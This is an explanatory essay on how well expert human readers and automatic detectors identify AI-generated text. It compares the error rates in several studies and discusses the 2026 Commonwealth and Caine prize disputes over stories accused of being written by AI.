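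Blind tests add expense and work, and they raise questions of consent. The Reading researchers had to pay for extra marking, and they used only about 5% of scripts partly because two of them had to submit everything live. Planting 299 human scripts in the same exams would have added about a quarter to the markers' work, so a university would have to spread them over several years. Reading's ethics lead treated the study as quality assurance, and nobody asked the markers for consent beforehand. Ding and colleagues told the graders about their experiment after grading and asked to use the results, and all of the graders agreed. The Dutch laboratory announces that tests will come but not when, which is a reasonable compromise.

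Geng and Poibeau raise the hardest objection, arguing that researchers have no consistent definition of LLM-generated text and that most detection studies cover only text produced by simple, direct prompts. People also edit what chatbots write and pick up habits from it, which makes human and machine text even harder to separate. Geng and Poibeau conclude that a detector's result should serve only as a reference, not as decisive evidence.

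A sound test needs a written rule about which kinds of help are allowed, and texts whose history the researchers recorded as they were made. They can then classify those texts, though not others, without a general theory of authorship. If most students come to write with some help from AI, readers' scores on purely human and purely AI essays will apply to a shrinking share of what students hand in, and scores on edited text will matter more.

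## Expert readers compared with automatic detectors

An expert needs about a working week to judge the 300 human-written texts needed for a sound test. Software can classify thousands in a day, so its error rates are easier to measure. Its users can also adjust its threshold for flagging text. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 300 articles that their five experts had read.

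### The same 300 articles

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, both open-source, measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because LLMs tend to choose more predictable words than people do. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to act as a detector, with and without a guide to the experts' methods. They ran Pangram in its standard setting and in one meant for disguised AI text.

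The table gives hit rates for three of the five sets of AI articles and for all 150 together.

| Detector | GPT-4o | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | All AI articles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Pangram, setting for disguised text | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| Pangram, standard setting | 100% | 100% | 90% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
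| GPTZero | 100% | 77% | 47% | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 87% | 23% | 72.7% | 2.0% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 73% | 7% | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o without the guide | 100% | 57% | 7% | 71.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o with the guide, reasoning first | 100% | 87% | 3% | 78.0% | 10.7% |

The published totals for Fast-DetectGPT (80.0% and 7.2%) don't match its results on the five sets, so the table gives the averages of those results.

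The panel and Pangram each missed one AI article. Pangram also wrongly flagged four human articles, while the panel wrongly flagged none. This is only weak evidence that the panel was better, because if both were equally likely to make such errors, all four would be Pangram's about one time in 16. Pangram classified 98.3% of the articles correctly, more than any single expert, including the best, Reader 5, at 96.0%.

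Every detector in the table caught all the plain GPT-4o articles, so a test on that model alone would have ranked them nearly equal. Their results differed more on the disguised articles. With a stricter threshold, Binoculars made no false alarms instead of two, but it caught 60 AI articles instead of 100.

### Whether the experts' guide passes on their skill

Russell and colleagues made the guide by paying each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, then arranging the clues under headings such as vocabulary and tone, with explanations and examples. If the guide captured their skill, a model that followed it should have come close to the experts' results.

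With the guide, GPT-4o caught more AI articles, mostly those by o1-pro, but it also wrongly flagged 16 human articles instead of 10. Its d′ over all 300 articles stayed at about 2, so the guide made it more likely to label a text AI-generated without making it better at telling the texts apart. The same guide had the opposite effect on o1, another OpenAI model. Across the five sets, o1's hit rate fell from 63% to 47%, and its false alarms fell from eight to none. A list of clues doesn't specify how many a text must contain before a reader should call it AI-generated, and the two models used different thresholds.

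GPT-4o's near-total failure on the disguised articles is partly due to the study's design. The researchers gave o1-pro the same guide GPT-4o used and told it to write articles that would escape a detector following that guide. A detector that looked only for the listed clues was bound to do badly. Four of the five experts still recognised most of these articles, so they must have used clues they had not listed, or judged the listed ones more finely than the guide could explain.

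It may still be possible to write the skill down. GPT-4o may have been a poor reader, and nobody appears to have given the guide to human novices and measured whether they improved. Russell and colleagues expected further training to narrow the gap between prompted models and people. Newer general-purpose models are good detectors without the guide.

### Software in late 2026

Desai and colleagues gave 72 models from 13 companies and research groups the same short instructions and one document at a time, without web access or examples. Each model had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, then estimate what share of the prose and of the ideas came from AI.

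On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (August 2024) correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote the prose 55% of the time (guessing would score 50%). GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 94%. These figures average four combinations of human and AI prose and ideas, including lightly edited human text, so they are lower than scores on fully human and fully AI texts would be. Across 61 of the models, accuracy closely followed a general index of capability (a correlation of 0.94).

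The researchers ran ten of the models on a much larger collection of 36,427 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The table compares three of them with Pangram 4.1. The false alarm rates come from 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human-written.

| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% (one text) |
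| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |

Pangram made no errors on 9,687 texts, so its true false alarm rate on texts like these is probably below 0.03%. The experts also made no errors on human articles, but they judged only 150, so all we can conclude is that their true rate is probably below 2%. Software is also much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram cost $376, while a panel of five experts paid $2.82 each per article would cost about $14,100.

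These results don't show that software has overtaken expert readers, because the main comparison included no human readers. The experts scored 99.3% on American journalism and imitations of it by 2024 models, while Gemini scored 97.3% on 24 datasets of very different material. Nobody appears to have tested expert readers and current detectors on the same current texts.

One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits. This conflict of interest is less worrying because the study's main finding is that a general chatbot can match the company's product. But the researchers also relied on Pangram for one test. The benchmark texts are public, so the models may have seen them in training. To check this, the researchers collected 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. They had no proof of who wrote the articles, so they measured how often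 the models agreed with Pangram, which was 93–98% of the time. This test counts mistakes shared by Pangram and a model as successes. A better check used 200 stories of known origin from after the models' training, on which accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

Old dates were another possible clue, as they are for human readers. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before LLMs. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four of its verdicts on prose or ideas, no more than rerunning the same test did. Dates therefore seem to have supported Opus 5.5's verdicts more often than they decided them.

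Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, reached a similar conclusion about Pangram in 2025. They tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on text by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and it was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. It remained largely accurate on passages under 50 words and on text rewritten by StealthGPT, a tool for disguising AI text. The other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, were unreliable on very short passages and could miss text rewritten by StealthGPT. The open-source detector was too weak for serious use. Detectors, like experts, therefore vary in accuracy, and a school buying one needs that product's own record.

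### Adding a reader to a detector

Kalashnikova and colleagues tested two detection tools on the texts that their lay readers had judged. The tools were right 88% of the time and the readers about 59%. The researchers take this as a reason to combine people with tools, but simply combining a tool's verdict with a reader's would not improve accuracy. If their errors are independent, the tool is about five times as likely as the reader to be right when they disagree, so the best policy is always to follow the tool.

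A second opinion helps when it is nearly as accurate as the first and makes mistakes on different texts, as was the case with the panel and Pangram. The panel missed an ordinary o1-pro article and Pangram missed a disguised one, but each caught the article the other missed. Flagging only the articles that both judged to be AI-generated would have caught 148 of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged no human ones. Flagging every article that either one suspected would have caught all 150 but wrongly flagged four human ones.

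Few institutions can afford five experts. Suppose that 5% of texts are AI-generated and one expert checks each text the software flags. Suppose also that this expert matches the individual experts' average, catching 86.9% of AI texts and wrongly flagging 5.6% of human ones. At Pangram's 2025 rates, about 66% of its flags alone would be correct. Requiring the expert to agree raises this to about 97% if the expert's errors are independent of Pangram's, but lowers the share of AI texts caught from 99% to 86%. If the expert instead wrongly flags half of the human texts that Pangram wrongly flags, only about 77% of the accusations would be correct. Such overlap is plausible because both may misclassify stiff, formal human prose. An expert who sees the software's score first is also likely to repeat its errors, so the expert should give a verdict before seeing it.

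Gemini 4 Carbon's single false alarm in the 2026 results suggests that its true false-alarm rate on such texts is below about 0.05%, so even if only 5% of texts were AI-generated, about 99% of its flags would be correct. Requiring an expert to agree with each flag would improve that very little and would miss about one in eight of the AI texts the software caught. Expert readers are now more useful for texts that differ from the benchmarks, such as those in a regional dialect or an unusual literary form, because nobody has measured the software's error rate on them.

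Face recognition provides the best evidence that one expert and one program can do better together. Phillips and colleagues tested face examiners and four algorithms on the same 20 pairs of photographs. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.96, compared with a median of 0.93 for the examiners. The researchers converted the algorithm's scores to the examiners' seven-point scale and averaged them with one examiner's ratings. The combination was more accurate than the algorithm alone, one examiner alone, or two examiners together.

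This result may not carry over easily to text. Averaging worked for faces because both partners gave graded answers, so a confident answer could outweigh a hesitant one. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's average scores for human and AI passages were almost at opposite ends of its scale. Averaging a reader's score with Pangram's would therefore nearly always give Pangram's verdict, since even a reader who was completely sure of the opposite could only bring the average to the middle. Averaging would also require readers to be more confident when they are right, and often they are not.

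### Reasons, and knowing the writer

Russell and colleagues argue that expert readers are worth their cost when the stakes are high, because they can explain their verdicts. A student can respond to the claim that every quotation in an essay sounds alike, but not to a detector's score of 0.98. In early 2025, the ability to explain a verdict gave expert readers a clear advantage over commercial detectors.

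Being able to explain a judgment is a smaller advantage for human experts now that models, such as those of Desai and colleagues, give reasons too. Different models' explanations mostly cite the same evidence and interpret it in the same way, but they differ more on which piece of evidence was decisive. An explanation can also be persuasive and wrong. When Claude Opus 5.5 used a date as evidence that a text was older than LLMs, but a model had written or reworded the prose from a person's ideas, its accuracy was 35%, compared with 80% normally. Human readers still have the advantage that an accused writer can question them, show them earlier work that uses the same phrases, and perhaps change their mind.

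A teacher may also know how a pupil normally writes. Software has this information mainly for people who have published a lot. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name the human author of a text, Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but none of the 91 by unfamiliar writers. The researchers gave the models no samples of a writer's earlier work, which a school could provide. None of the experiments on teachers let them compare a suspicious essay with the pupil's previous ones, so nobody knows how much that comparison helps.

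### Two disputed prizes

The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize shows how these kinds of judgement can conflict when nobody can check the answer. The literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners in May. According to Scroll.in, the writer and researcher Nabeel S Qureshi then said that passages in "The Serpent in the Grove", by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, were typical of ChatGPT. A research scientist at Pangram said that three of the five winning stories seemed partly or wholly AI-generated. The authors strongly denied it.

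Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), responded that the magazine had shown Nazir's story to Claude. Claude's answer was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few passages did not fit the pattern and might be a human core. Rausing added that this verdict could reflect AI bias, and that the truth might never be known. Many people mocked Granta for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues defend the magazine as "just a few months early", since the newest models match specialised detectors. This supports the method in general, but doesn't establish that Claude's answer about one story in May was right.

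The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use AI tools in its review. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, explains that the tools can't provide conclusive evidence on their own and that uploading unpublished work raises questions of ownership and consent. Human readers avoid the second problem. The foundation interviewed all five regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. It concluded that AI had not been used to write the stories, and Nazir went on to win the overall prize.

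A similar dispute followed in October, when The Atlantic reported that Pangram flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the Caine Prize-winning story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. Kundizeza denied using AI. The Atlantic defended its article in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award, then came the AI* (2026) by pointing out that Pangram rated all 25 previous winners entirely human. This is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because by the rule of three, 25 stories without a false alarm are consistent with a rate of up to about 12%. Pangram's record on thousands of benchmark texts is much stronger evidence, but it mostly concerns other kinds of writing.

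The organisers hired an independent digital forensic investigator to analyse the files. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, four successive drafts took up to 27 hours of work. The reviewers also interviewed the author, the judges and the story's first publisher. They found no evidence that an AI had produced the story and confirmed the award.

Neither case counts as a hit or a false alarm for any detector, because outsiders can't establish whether a machine wrote the text. The reviewers had evidence that a detector lacks. A file's history shows when words entered a document but not where they came from, so the reviewers also needed interviews and correspondence to interpret it. People have to do this work, and it takes skills closer to an investigator's than to those of the five experts.

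People also decide which texts to test. NPR notes that all the authors accused in this year's literary scandals were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors misclassified non-native English writing as AI-generated. The study predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. But even an unbiased detector will lead to unequal accusations if people mostly use it on writers they already doubt. The Caine Prize has announced that for its 2027 award it will publish a process for reviewing concerns and require an AI declaration from every shortlisted writer.
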